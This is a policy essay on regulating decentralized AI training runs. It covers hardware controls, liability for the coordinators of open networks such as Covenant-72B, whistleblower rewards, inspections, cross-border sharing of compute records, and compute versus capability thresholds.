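A chip that can be switched off remotely is an obvious target for attack. A criminal or hostile government that gained control of a licensing system could disable chips used by hospitals and companies as well as by AI developers. Location checks alone carry less risk because they need no off-switch, but they do need an outside connection, which some secure data centers deliberately lack.

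Owners may also attack the mechanism. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be unbreakable. For companies and private groups, tampering only has to cost more than complying. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so for thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find traces. This argument is more convincing for a run that needs 75,000 chips than for one that needs 540. It is weakest for fixed sets, where O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect separate groups.

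Privacy depends mostly on what the chip reports. IAPS says its system would let owners make verifiable claims about their chips' approximate locations without letting regulators monitor them at will. Signed totals reveal less than an inspection of the customer's code. A report from CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, recommends funding research into these mechanisms. A registry would still give governments a list of everyone with serious computing power, and Ansari warns that an oppressive government could misuse it.

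Foreign governments worry that if the United States controlled the licences, it could shut down their AI industries in a dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often held up as a model for AI treaties, cannot switch off a member's reactors. Petrie and colleagues would require several governments to approve licences and would use open-source designs that outsiders could check. Ansari replies that nobody has worked out such a system in detail and rates remote shutdown as politically speculative.

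Built-in controls might lead customers to buy chips from other suppliers. CSIS asks whether such controls would damage trust in American technology, and a buyer who suspects a hidden off-switch has little reason to believe assurances that the chip only reports its location. Supporters answer that tracking could make exports easier, because a government that can check where chips are has less need to ban sales to whole countries. CNAS proposes exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, which would give buyers something in return. But O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before lifting existing controls.

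## Legal responsibility for those who run or build open training networks

A regulator that tries to find a decentralized training run by its hardware has to find the nodes one at a time. It could instead place duties on the people who design the network, run it or profit from it. In a permissionless network, these people may be strangers rather than employees of one company that answers for them all, so a law has to specify who is responsible for what. Covenant-72B is a useful test case because its organizers published a detailed account of the run.

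### Who did what in the Covenant run

The model was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own digital token, TAO, for AI work. BlockEden.xyz (2026) counts 128 "subnets", each a market for a different kind of task. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network converts the scores into TAO. The company Covenant AI ran the training on Subnet 3.

| Role | In this run | Knows | Controls | Earns |
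|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol author | Researchers who published the training method | How the method works | Nothing, once it is public | Nothing from publication itself |
| Coordinator and validator | Covenant AI and its scoring software | Design, data, progress | Nearly every decision about the run | TAO |
| Hardware contributor | At least 70 participants | The model and their share of the data | Their own machines | TAO, according to score |
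| Token holder | Anyone who owns TAO | Possibly nothing about the run | Disputed | A profit if TAO rises |
| Publisher of the weights | Covenant AI | How the finished model performs | Release and license | Nothing from downloads |

Covenant AI had by far the most control. It chose the model's design and training data. Too few participants turned up, so the run needed longer to reach its token target, and Lidin and colleagues kept the learning rate (which scales each correction to the parameters) flat for 13,500 steps. They later fine-tuned the model outside the network. Learn Bittensor describes a Christmas Day attack on the subnet that kept its developers awake for 48 hours. Covenant AI could therefore comply with a duty to test the model, report on it or halt the run.

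A contributor could do much less. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, so one contributor supplied about 6% of a round. The organizers kept more participants active than they needed, to replace dropouts. Ordering one contributor to stop would therefore have had almost no effect, though ordering all of them to stop would have ended the run. If 70 people shared the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP equally, each performed about 6.9 × 10²¹, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

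Researchers who publish a training method cannot control strangers who use it. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, the public method behind Covenant. But Lidin and Sarfi helped develop the method and then used it to train Covenant-72B. A law could hold them responsible for running the training but not for the paper.

People disagree about how much power the token's holders and founders have. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports its claim that co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending TAO payments to the company's subnets. Steeves denied being able to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. If Dare is right, a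 regulator could hold both Steeves and the coordinator responsible. On either account, an ordinary TAO holder could not suspend the payments.

The network also continued after its coordinator, Covenant AI, left. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Subnet 3 then took the name Teutonic and planned a much larger model. A legal duty would have passed to Covenant AI's successor only if it applied to whoever coordinates training, rather than to Covenant AI by name.

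### The provider under European law

Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a group has a model developed for it by different people and releases the model, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". Depending on the case, the group itself might be the provider instead.

Covenant is an easy case because the AI Act defines a provider partly as someone who releases a model under their own name or trademark. The company coordinated the run and released the result, and Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* calls it "our first large-scale 72B LLM training run". TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* describes how Gradients, another Bittensor subnet, later trained the model further. Gradients would be the provider of its own version only if it passed the one-third threshold for modifications, which is unlikely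 for work of this kind.

As the provider of a general-purpose model, Covenant AI would benefit from the act's open-source exemption. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Covenant-72B's Apache license allows this. Covenant AI's income in TAO probably doesn't disqualify it, because the guidelines' examples of monetization all concern what users have to pay or give up.

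The exemption removes the duties to keep technical documentation and to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack.

Subnet 3's planned model could reach that level. Training a conventional model with a trillion parameters takes 6 × 10¹² operations per token, so it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after

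10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 trillion tokens

which is only about 50% more text than Covenant used. A model that activates only some of its parameters for each token could train on more.

The security duty would be especially hard for an open network to meet. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious cybersecurity breach, yet every Covenant participant had a full copy of the model throughout training, so the coordinator could not have tested it for dangerous abilities before outsiders had it. To comply, a network might have to screen participants or use a training method that gives each of them only part of the model.

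### A network with no coordinator

Suppose 500 strangers run the same published software. The software chooses validators automatically, every participant ends up with the finished model, and one of them uploads it to a public site. The Commission usually treats the coordinator as the responsible party, but this network has no coordinator.

The network itself might be the provider, since the act's definition covers any "other body" as well as people and companies. But the Commission would have nowhere to send its questions and no assets to fine. The uploader is easier to find and did release the model, but contributed perhaps a five-hundredth of the training, so it is doubtful that this person "developed" it. The hosting site isn't the provider, because the guidelines assign that role to the developer who uploads a model, not the repository.

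The act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A network of unpaid volunteers could also argue that it has no such activity, so the act does not apply to it.

Leaderless training may remain rare for practical reasons. According to Learn Bittensor, Bitcoin can tolerate up to 49% of its participants being dishonest, whereas AI training can tolerate only about 5% to 7.5% error. The training figure comes from one project's experience and is not a mathematical limit, but it suggests that someone will usually have to watch over a run. That person is an obvious candidate for the provider.

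California's definition of a developer is slightly broader. It includes a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which fits a coordinator well, but that person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A coordinator could argue that the contributors used the computing power, though a court might reply that a coordinator can use machines it doesn't own, as cloud customers do. New York's "acting in concert" wording may avoid some of this argument. No open run has come near either state's threshold.

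### Precedents from decentralized finance

American courts have already had to decide who is responsible for software that nobody admits to running. In decentralized finance, blockchain programs trade, lend or move money without a bank. A project's token holders often vote on how to run it and call themselves a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO).

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows that a DAO can be a defendant. The US derivatives regulator sued it for running an illegal trading platform, which its founders had previously run through a company. A federal court in California let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023 the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website offline. The DAO never appeared in court to defend itself.

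*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further and addressed the members' own liability. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 a judge in the same district allowed the claims against the DAO and three of the firms to continue, because the investor had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that those firms helped to run it. The judge did not decide whether the three firms were in fact partners. If they were, each could be liable for all of Lido's debts. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth firm because the investor had alleged too little about its involvement.

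By that reasoning, a large TAO holder who helped manage a training network would face more legal risk than someone who bought a few tokens. A hardware contributor paid by results looks more like a supplier than a partner, unless they also take part in decisions.

One of two cases about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, concerns the software, and the other concerns one of its authors. In the software case, *Van Loon v. Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable programs. According to Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026), the court held that programs nobody has the keys to alter are not "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. A training network could rarely use this argument while its organizers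 are still adjusting the run, and the court interpreted only one word in one statute.

Despite that ruling, a New York jury in August 2025 convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors were free to retry those charges. Prosecutors also pointed to Storm's part in running the website and profiting from the service, so the case was about more than publishing code.

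Courts have found it easier to hold a conventional operator responsible. In September a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service called Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The deciding issues in the appeal were where the trial took place and whether the evidence tied Sterlingov to the service, not whether an operator could be responsible.

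These cases suggest that American courts will look for someone who runs the system, whatever its organizers call it. They offer less guidance on what happens after a model is finished. A court that shuts down an exchange's website can stop future trades there, but shutting down a training network does not remove the copies of a model that participants already have.

### The failed safe harbor for software authors

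Congress has considered protecting developers who write financial software but do not control it. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would have stopped regulators from classifying them as money transmitters. The Rage reports that it was part of the Clarity Act, a larger cryptocurrency bill that the House passed in 2025 and the Senate Banking Committee approved 15 to 9 in May 2026. The Clarity Act failed to advance in the full Senate on 15 September, with Democrats and a few Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026).

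The protection would not have covered AI training, but its test of control could be applied there. Coin Center, which campaigned for the provision, explains that another part of the bill separated decentralized trading protocols from "non-decentralized" ones, whose operators could face regulation. Under a similar test for training networks, publishing SparseLoCo would not expose researchers to regulation, but Covenant AI could face it as a coordinator.

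### Licensing the operator

A license is the only main option that applies before training begins. To get one, the coordinator of a run above a certain size would have to show how it would test the model, who could stop the run and how. Inspectors might find an open run easier to follow than a company's. Covenant AI, for example, published unfinished versions of its model that anyone could test.

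Networks large enough to need a license will probably pay their participants. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) compares Folding@home, which relied on volunteers, with Bitcoin, which pays its miners. At its peak, Folding@home had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024, whereas Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. A government could therefore require a license to pay people for taking part in training. This would work only if somebody could turn the payments off, and Dare and Steeves disagree about whether anybody could.

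Licensing would burden small teams most, since a large company already has lawyers and safety staff. A threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt every run on an open network so far. Licensing would do little about a leaderless network, because nobody would apply for the license.

### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under a negligence rule, a victim must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A coordinator who released a model without testing it might well be negligent. A contributor probably wouldn't be, because it is hard to name a precaution that one of 70 participants should have taken. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, which is simpler but could make people pay for harm they had no way to prevent.

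How the law divides damages among contributors matters as much as which liability rule it chooses. Suppose a court awards $100 million for harm caused by a model like Covenant's. If 70 contributors split the damages equally, each pays about $1.4 million. If each is liable for the whole amount, as partners can be, the victim can demand all $100 million from the richest contributor, a risk that would deter most people from renting out eight chips.

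The coordinator may not be able to pay either. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, it sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. That is a tenth of the award in this example, and less than the EU's maximum fine of €15 million for a provider with little turnover. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster also has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

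Mandatory insurance would mean that a solvent company covers the coordinator's liability. The insurer would want to see safety tests before setting a price, so it would do some of the regulator's work. But it has almost no past claims to base that price on, and a small network might be unable to find an insurer. A network could instead set aside some of its rewards to compensate victims. It would need to hold this reserve in ordinary money, because a disaster caused by its own model could sharply reduce the value of its token. TAO fell 15% just on the news of Covenant AI's departure, and such a disaster could cause a much larger fall.

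### Publishers, hosts and small contributors

A law could also require whoever publishes a model's weights to test the model first and name the organization that trained it. This would cover a leaderless network when someone releases its model. Hosting sites, which are few and easy to find, could check that large models come with this information and remove those that don't. Most of these sites already have some procedure for complaints.

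The duty is better at slowing distribution than at reversing it. Covenant's license lets anyone repost the weights, and at least 70 participants had copies before the release. Hosts would also tend to protect themselves by removing models they are unsure about, including harmless ones from students and researchers who never answered a form. Since a host can't determine training compute from the weights, it would have to accept the publisher's figure or set its limit by model size.

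Any of these rules could include a safe harbor for small contributors. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP, about what one H100 performs in a month at 40% of its peak speed, would clearly separate the two best-documented runs. Agora's 330 nodes averaged 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, far below the limit, while Covenant's participants averaged up to seven times the limit. Covenant's participants were also spending about $8,400 a week on hardware, so it is fairer to treat them as businesses.

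Size should not be the only condition for protection. A contributor who helps choose the data or votes on the release has some control, however little computing they supply. The protection could also end when a regulator publicly orders a run to stop. Contributors would then not need to investigate a network before joining, but they could not ignore an order. This would give a regulator some power even over a network with no coordinator, at least over participants it could identify.

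### Objections and the case for openness

Liability for authors raises the most serious free-speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though governments can still regulate what code does. Covenant-72B was trained with SparseLoCo, which builds on Google DeepMind's DiLoCo. If authors were responsible for every use of their methods, Google would be partly responsible for Covenant-72B, and researchers would have good reason to stop publishing. A duty on coordinators avoids most of these problems because it applies to running a training job.

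Open-source developers also worry about liability, because many maintain software unpaid in their spare time and even a lawsuit they would win could ruin them. A rule that exempts authors but covers "operators" has to distinguish fixing a bug from running the network. The developers who spent 48 hours repairing Subnet 3 were arguably doing both.

Organizers could also move abroad. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, some people connected with its training subnet moved to a different network, according to *OAPN #3*, the newsletter of OpenAgents, the project they joined. They left because of a quarrel, not a law, but their move shows that such skills transfer easily between networks. The EU's duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so moving abroad would change the odds of enforcement more than the provider's legal obligations.

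The networks' own case is that a few companies will otherwise control a technology that everybody depends on. Long, writing for Pluralis, wants a publicly owned competitor to what he calls an "emerging oligopoly", with guaranteed access to its models and research that is open to people outside the large laboratories. Heavy duties could strengthen that oligopoly by driving out small competitors such as Covenant AI. The present danger from these models also looks small. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026". (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open developers.)

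Openness makes a training run easier to inspect but does not make the finished model safe. Long's examples of useful small projects include changing the safety profile set by a model's designers, and he leaves the effect on AI safety to later posts. A coordinator could publish its data, code and weights and still release a model that helps people do serious harm. Requiring the coordinator to test for this risk before release would delay the release, but anyone could still join the network or own a share of the result.

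## Informants, inspections and information sharing between countries

A duty on a network's coordinator only helps if the regulator knows the run exists. When a developer hides a run, cloud records or power readings may reveal one site without linking it to the others. An employee, a supplier or a bank can sometimes make that link because they may know about several sites.

### Why more sites mean more informants

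A run at many small sites needs more staff than one in a single data center, since somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines at every location. Rahman recommends rewards for informants partly for this reason. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the operation, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes that one person per site knows about the run and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it.

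| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites in Rahman's simulation | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 2% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 29% |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | Almost 100% |

In the table's middle row, MIRI's memory limit on unregistered clusters would increase the number of sites about fivefold and raise the chance of a report to 82%. It would not affect the other two rows, where the simulated sites already comply with the limit. MIRI expects a secret network to need "tens of thousands of nodes", several times as many as the largest run in the table uses. But a run just large enough to break MIRI's ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, could involve two sites and very few people.

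Assuming one informed person per site probably overestimates how many people know about the training. A technician can look after several sites, and someone who installs a single server may not know that it is part of a larger system. The engineers who manage the training do know, but a developer doesn't need many more of them for 34 sites than for five.

Informants matter less for open networks like Covenant's, whose organizers publish what they are doing. An insider could still report that an organizer had understated how much compute was used or concealed a worrying test result.

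### How a reward program works

The usual model is the informant program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The program pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million, and the law protects them from retaliation by their employers. Rahman credits the program with recovering billions of dollars.

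The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar program for export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the text introduced in April 2025, it would work like this:

1. An informant, who need not be an American citizen, reports a violation through a secure website or anonymously through a lawyer.
2. The Bureau has 60 days to decide whether the report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation. It normally has another 180 days to finish.
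3. If the information was new and leads to a fine, the informant can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. The Bureau may insist on knowing the informant's identity before it pays.

An informant would receive between $1 million and $3 million from a $10 million fine. Compliance staff usually couldn't claim a reward for information they learned through their jobs, but they could if they had reported the problem internally and waited 120 days. An employee who was fired for reporting could get the job back with double the lost pay. The Bureau could also bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible.

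The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds' bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* indicates that the passed version kept the reward percentages and the 60-day deadline. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), and whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate's bill as pending in the House on 11 June. By early December there was no sign that the House had passed it. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, but this is not one of them. Faisal lists the three as the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the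 MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

Even if it became law, the act would reward only reports about illegal exports, so an engineer who reported an undeclared training run on legally bought chips would get nothing. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs, but a share of the fine would be a weak incentive under some AI laws. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield $100,000 to $300,000, and under the SEC's own rules the informant would get nothing, because the penalty has to exceed $1 million. A European fine of €15 million would yield €1.5 million to €4.5 million, if the Commission could collect it. Someone who informed on a bankrupt network would get nothing, so a fixed reward might work better.

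California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation but offers them no reward. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, a group that would not normally include a technician at a remote site.

Rahman rates the burden of reward programs on everyone except the agency as "very low". The main burden is on the agency, which has to separate real reports from false ones sent by competitors and angry former employees.

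### What purchase and payment records can show

The same person may pay the bills for several sites even if an outsider could not recognize any data exchange between them. Invoices for chips, rent, electricity and wages can therefore show common ownership, which power readings cannot.

Invoices can also put an upper limit on how much computing was possible. Suppose investigators find that one holding company bought 540 H100s and had them delivered to 34 addresses. At their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than the EU's threshold. The invoices would give inspectors a list of places to visit, though they would not show that anyone had trained a model.

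Rahman considers purchases worth millions to billions of dollars easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. This is plausible for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which cost $3.8 billion in the simulation. It is less convincing for the $31 million run at 34 sites, or about $900,000 a site, which is an ordinary amount for a company to spend on servers. Smuggling is another reason for doubt, since Senator Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that each carried out transactions worth more than $100 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China.

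Investigators usually need a reason to look at a company's accounts, such as an informant's report or a bank's warning. American banks already report suspected evasion of export controls, and the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security have sent them lists of warning signs. An undeclared training run on legally obtained chips would show few of those signs, and a developer who already owned the hardware would have no large purchase to explain.

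Payments in an open network can be easier to trace. A blockchain such as Bittensor's shows which accounts receive rewards but not who owns them. The exchanges where participants sell their tokens often have to identify customers, so authorities could get some of the owners' names through a court order.

### Short-notice inspections

Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China could order an inspection of a specific site that a member suspected, or choose sites at random. Random visits would be an inefficient way to find hidden nodes. Suppose 34 of a country's 10,000 server rooms belong to one run and inspectors visit 200. Their chance of entering at least one of the 34 is

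1 − (1 − 34 ÷ 10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 49%

and they would still have to recognize what they had found. Inspections are more promising when an informant, an invoice or a missing chip has already pointed to an address.

One site can reveal much more than its own activity. A node has to know where to send its updates, so its software or account records may identify the server that merges them, or other participants. In DiLoCo and similar methods it also holds a full copy of the model, which shows the number of parameters. If a training log gives the number of tokens processed across the whole network, inspectors can estimate the total without finding another site. For 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it is

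6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A node in a peer-to-peer network may hold information only about its current partners, and an operator who hears about the first inspection can warn the others. Newer training methods also let a run continue when nodes disappear. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, writing that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen was the most that the New START treaty allowed each country in a year, and both used nearly all of that allowance at first. The US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides together, or about 18 a year each over nine years. But the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

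New START is also a better precedent for checking a register than for finding hidden sites, because its inspectors visited declared bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what Rahman has in mind. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member's country, declared or not, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that an inspection could disprove, or to invite a similar demand in return.

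Domestic inspections are legally simpler but still intrusive. American inspectors would normally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter private premises, and an innocent company would have to let them examine machines holding its customers' data.

### One run in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company trains one model at rented sites in Germany, California and a third country that has copied California's threshold. Suppose also that all three governments require cloud providers to report large training jobs, which none of them does in this form today.

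| Site | Operations performed there | Local threshold | What the regulator holds | Whom it may tell abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Provider's report on the German site | Regulators with an EU confidentiality arrangement |
| California | 7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Provider's report on the Californian site | No foreign regulator named in SB 53 |
| Third country | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Provider's report on the local site | Depends on its own law and agreements |

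Each site is below the local threshold, but the total of 1.38 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above all three. The developer's duties are the same as for a run at one site, so an honest developer would report the total to California, and to the EU if it offered the model there. The regulators need one another's records only to check the developer's report or to detect a failure to report. Ansari points out that existing American, European and British arrangements rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

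The limits in the last column come from confidentiality rules. Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets that regulators receive, but it lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. California's SB 53 lets the state pass safety reports to the federal government and other state bodies. It doesn't mention foreign regulators, so a cloud report might have to reach them through the federal government.

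The record that would reveal the total is short:

- **Owner:** the company or person that ultimately controls the job, with an identifier that all three countries use.
- **Operations:** the number performed at the site so far.
- **Dates:** when the job began and ended.
- **Linked sites:** any other locations with which the job regularly exchanges large amounts of data.

A regulator who knows the owner and the number of operations for each of the three entries can add up the operations. A company training three unrelated models could reach the same total, so the dates and links help to show that the entries belong to one run. If the sites have different owners, the links may be the only connection between them. The regulator doesn't need the model, its code or its training data for any of this.

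Regulators would also have to decide when to send a record. A rule that triggered sharing at half the local threshold would work here, because the sites are at 80%, 70% and 60% of theirs. It would fail if the same run were spread equally over ten countries with California's threshold, because the share in each country would reach only 14% of that threshold. Records would also have to arrive quickly. A typical frontier training run lasts about 100 days, so an answer that took four months would arrive after the run had ended.

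### Existing channels

Within the EU the problem is much smaller, since the AI Office supervises the largest models for all 27 member countries. If the three sites were in Germany, France and Spain, the Office could ask the developer about all of them. It could not do the same for sites outside the EU unless the developer offered the model in the EU.

The international network of AI institutes, which nine governments and the EU set up in 2024, does not include China. The network could design a common form for exchanging records, but its members would have little to put in it. They mostly test models and compare methods, and many cannot compel a company to provide anything. Ansari notes that Britain's institute evaluates models by agreement with developers.

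Export-control authorities hold more useful data, including who bought restricted chips and where they were supposed to go. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement already exchange some information about sales of military and dual-use technology. These records could show that one buyer had chips at all three sites, but not what the chips were doing. Sales that need no license may leave no record.

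Nvidia may soon see more than any of these bodies. Faisal reports that the company announced on 30 November that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The US government could then learn where one company's chips were in several countries without asking those countries' governments, which would have no right to the same information.

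On the same day, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The announced plans do not include sharing compute records, but incident reporting would at least give governments a reason to create a secure channel. Britain wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it might arrive at the summit with few legal powers to collect such records. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions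 and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

### How financial regulators share information

Financial regulators already exchange the kind of information that governing decentralized AI training across borders would require. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, which gives them a secure network for sharing information. A unit can answer another's request or send a warning unprompted, and the recipient needs the sender's permission to pass the material on.

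Securities regulators have a separate agreement, run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions. Its more than 120 signatories help one another obtain bank records, trading records and the names of beneficial owners. Before joining, a regulator has to show that its own law allows it to collect this information and share it abroad.

An AI agreement could usefully copy that entry condition by requiring each regulator to have the power to obtain the four-part record and send it to the others, with a ban on using it for anything except enforcing compute rules. Obtaining the record would be the difficult part, because no government requires a standard log of large computing jobs, whereas banks have kept detailed transaction records for decades.

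### Treaty designs

Under the treaty MIRI proposes, members would declare their clusters to a common technical body, so the three sites would appear in the same register before training began. Ansari describes another proposal by Belfield, which would combine national compute rules with an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies.

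Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying international agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three depend on hardware, either inside the chips or attached to them, and three on people, including informants and intelligence work. The advantage of independence is easy to calculate. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only

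0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

of the time. For the next several years, though, a treaty would have to rely mainly on people, because Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms it would need most are the least mature. Three layers with the same odds would miss one violation in eight. Baker and colleagues also designed their system for projects with thousands of high-end chips, far more than a single small node contains, so inspectors would have to discover the network before the hardware checks were much use.

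### Secrets, mistrust and state-run projects

Even the four-part record is commercially sensitive, and companies have reason to doubt that governments will keep it confidential. In November, Brian Mast, who chairs the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under export-control law to publish details of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Mast may have had good reasons, but a foreign regulator asked to send secrets to Washington would take the disclosure into account.

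Governments worry more about giving intelligence to rivals. A list of a country's largest computing sites would help a rival's spies and, in a war, the people choosing targets. A neutral body could limit what each country learns by holding the records and telling members only when a total crossed a threshold, but it would still have the full list. Mistrust between the United States and China makes agreement on such a body harder. In July, China condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

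Countries that don't share information leave gaps in the compute total. If the third country in the example shared nothing, the other two regulators could add up only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the AI Office's threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's. Member countries could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, or require developers to declare their foreign sites. A declaration requirement needs no treaty and places little burden on honest companies, and a false declaration would be grounds for prosecution.

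Most of these methods work badly against a project run by a government, which can refuse to admit inspectors and order its banks to stay silent. Foreigners can claim American rewards, but American courts cannot protect a technician who is still in the country running the project. Rahman rates the effectiveness of reward programs as high against private groups and low against states, and that of inspections as medium against both. The rating for inspections seems optimistic without a treaty. Under a treaty, a refusal would be a violation that the other members could see, even if they never learned what was in the building.

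## Moving the legal trigger from compute to capability, deployment or developer

Cloud reports, chip registries and inspections help regulators estimate how much computing went into a model. If that figure is too hard to obtain, a law could instead impose duties when a model shows a certain ability, when enough people use it, when its developer reaches a certain size, or when an official designates it.

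These triggers give very different results for a model that no company made. Suppose each of the 500 strangers in the earlier network, which has no coordinator, contributes a server with eight H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the servers perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in about five months. One participant then publishes the weights. The group has no revenue, and nobody offers the model as an online service. The training compute is over the EU's threshold but well below California's and New York's.

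### Ball's objections to compute thresholds

Writing in Hyperdimensional in 2024, Dean Ball raised the problem of split training runs and also a conflict that affects cluster registers too. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a compute threshold, while more efficient training is a reason to lower it. To illustrate the gain in efficiency, he cites GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks.

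*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI that defends thresholds, cites an estimate of this effect. Better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. Three years would bring four doublings, so a developer could match a model of 10²⁶ FLOP with

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is below even the EU's threshold.

Ball also pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which improve by reasoning for longer about each question. He thought SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would probably not have covered either version then available, although it was meant for the next generation of models. He still considered compute a fair way to identify the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. His deeper worry was that any regulation of models would drive development underground, as prohibition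 did with drugs, and a better trigger would not resolve that.

### Measured capability

A law with a capability trigger must specify a dangerous ability, a test for it and the score at which duties begin. For example, it might require extra security for any model that gives people without scientific training substantial help with a biological weapon. This requirement would apply regardless of where the model was trained or how many developers worked on it in turn. The trigger could therefore cover the chain of ten developers and the distilled student models that the compute rules miss.

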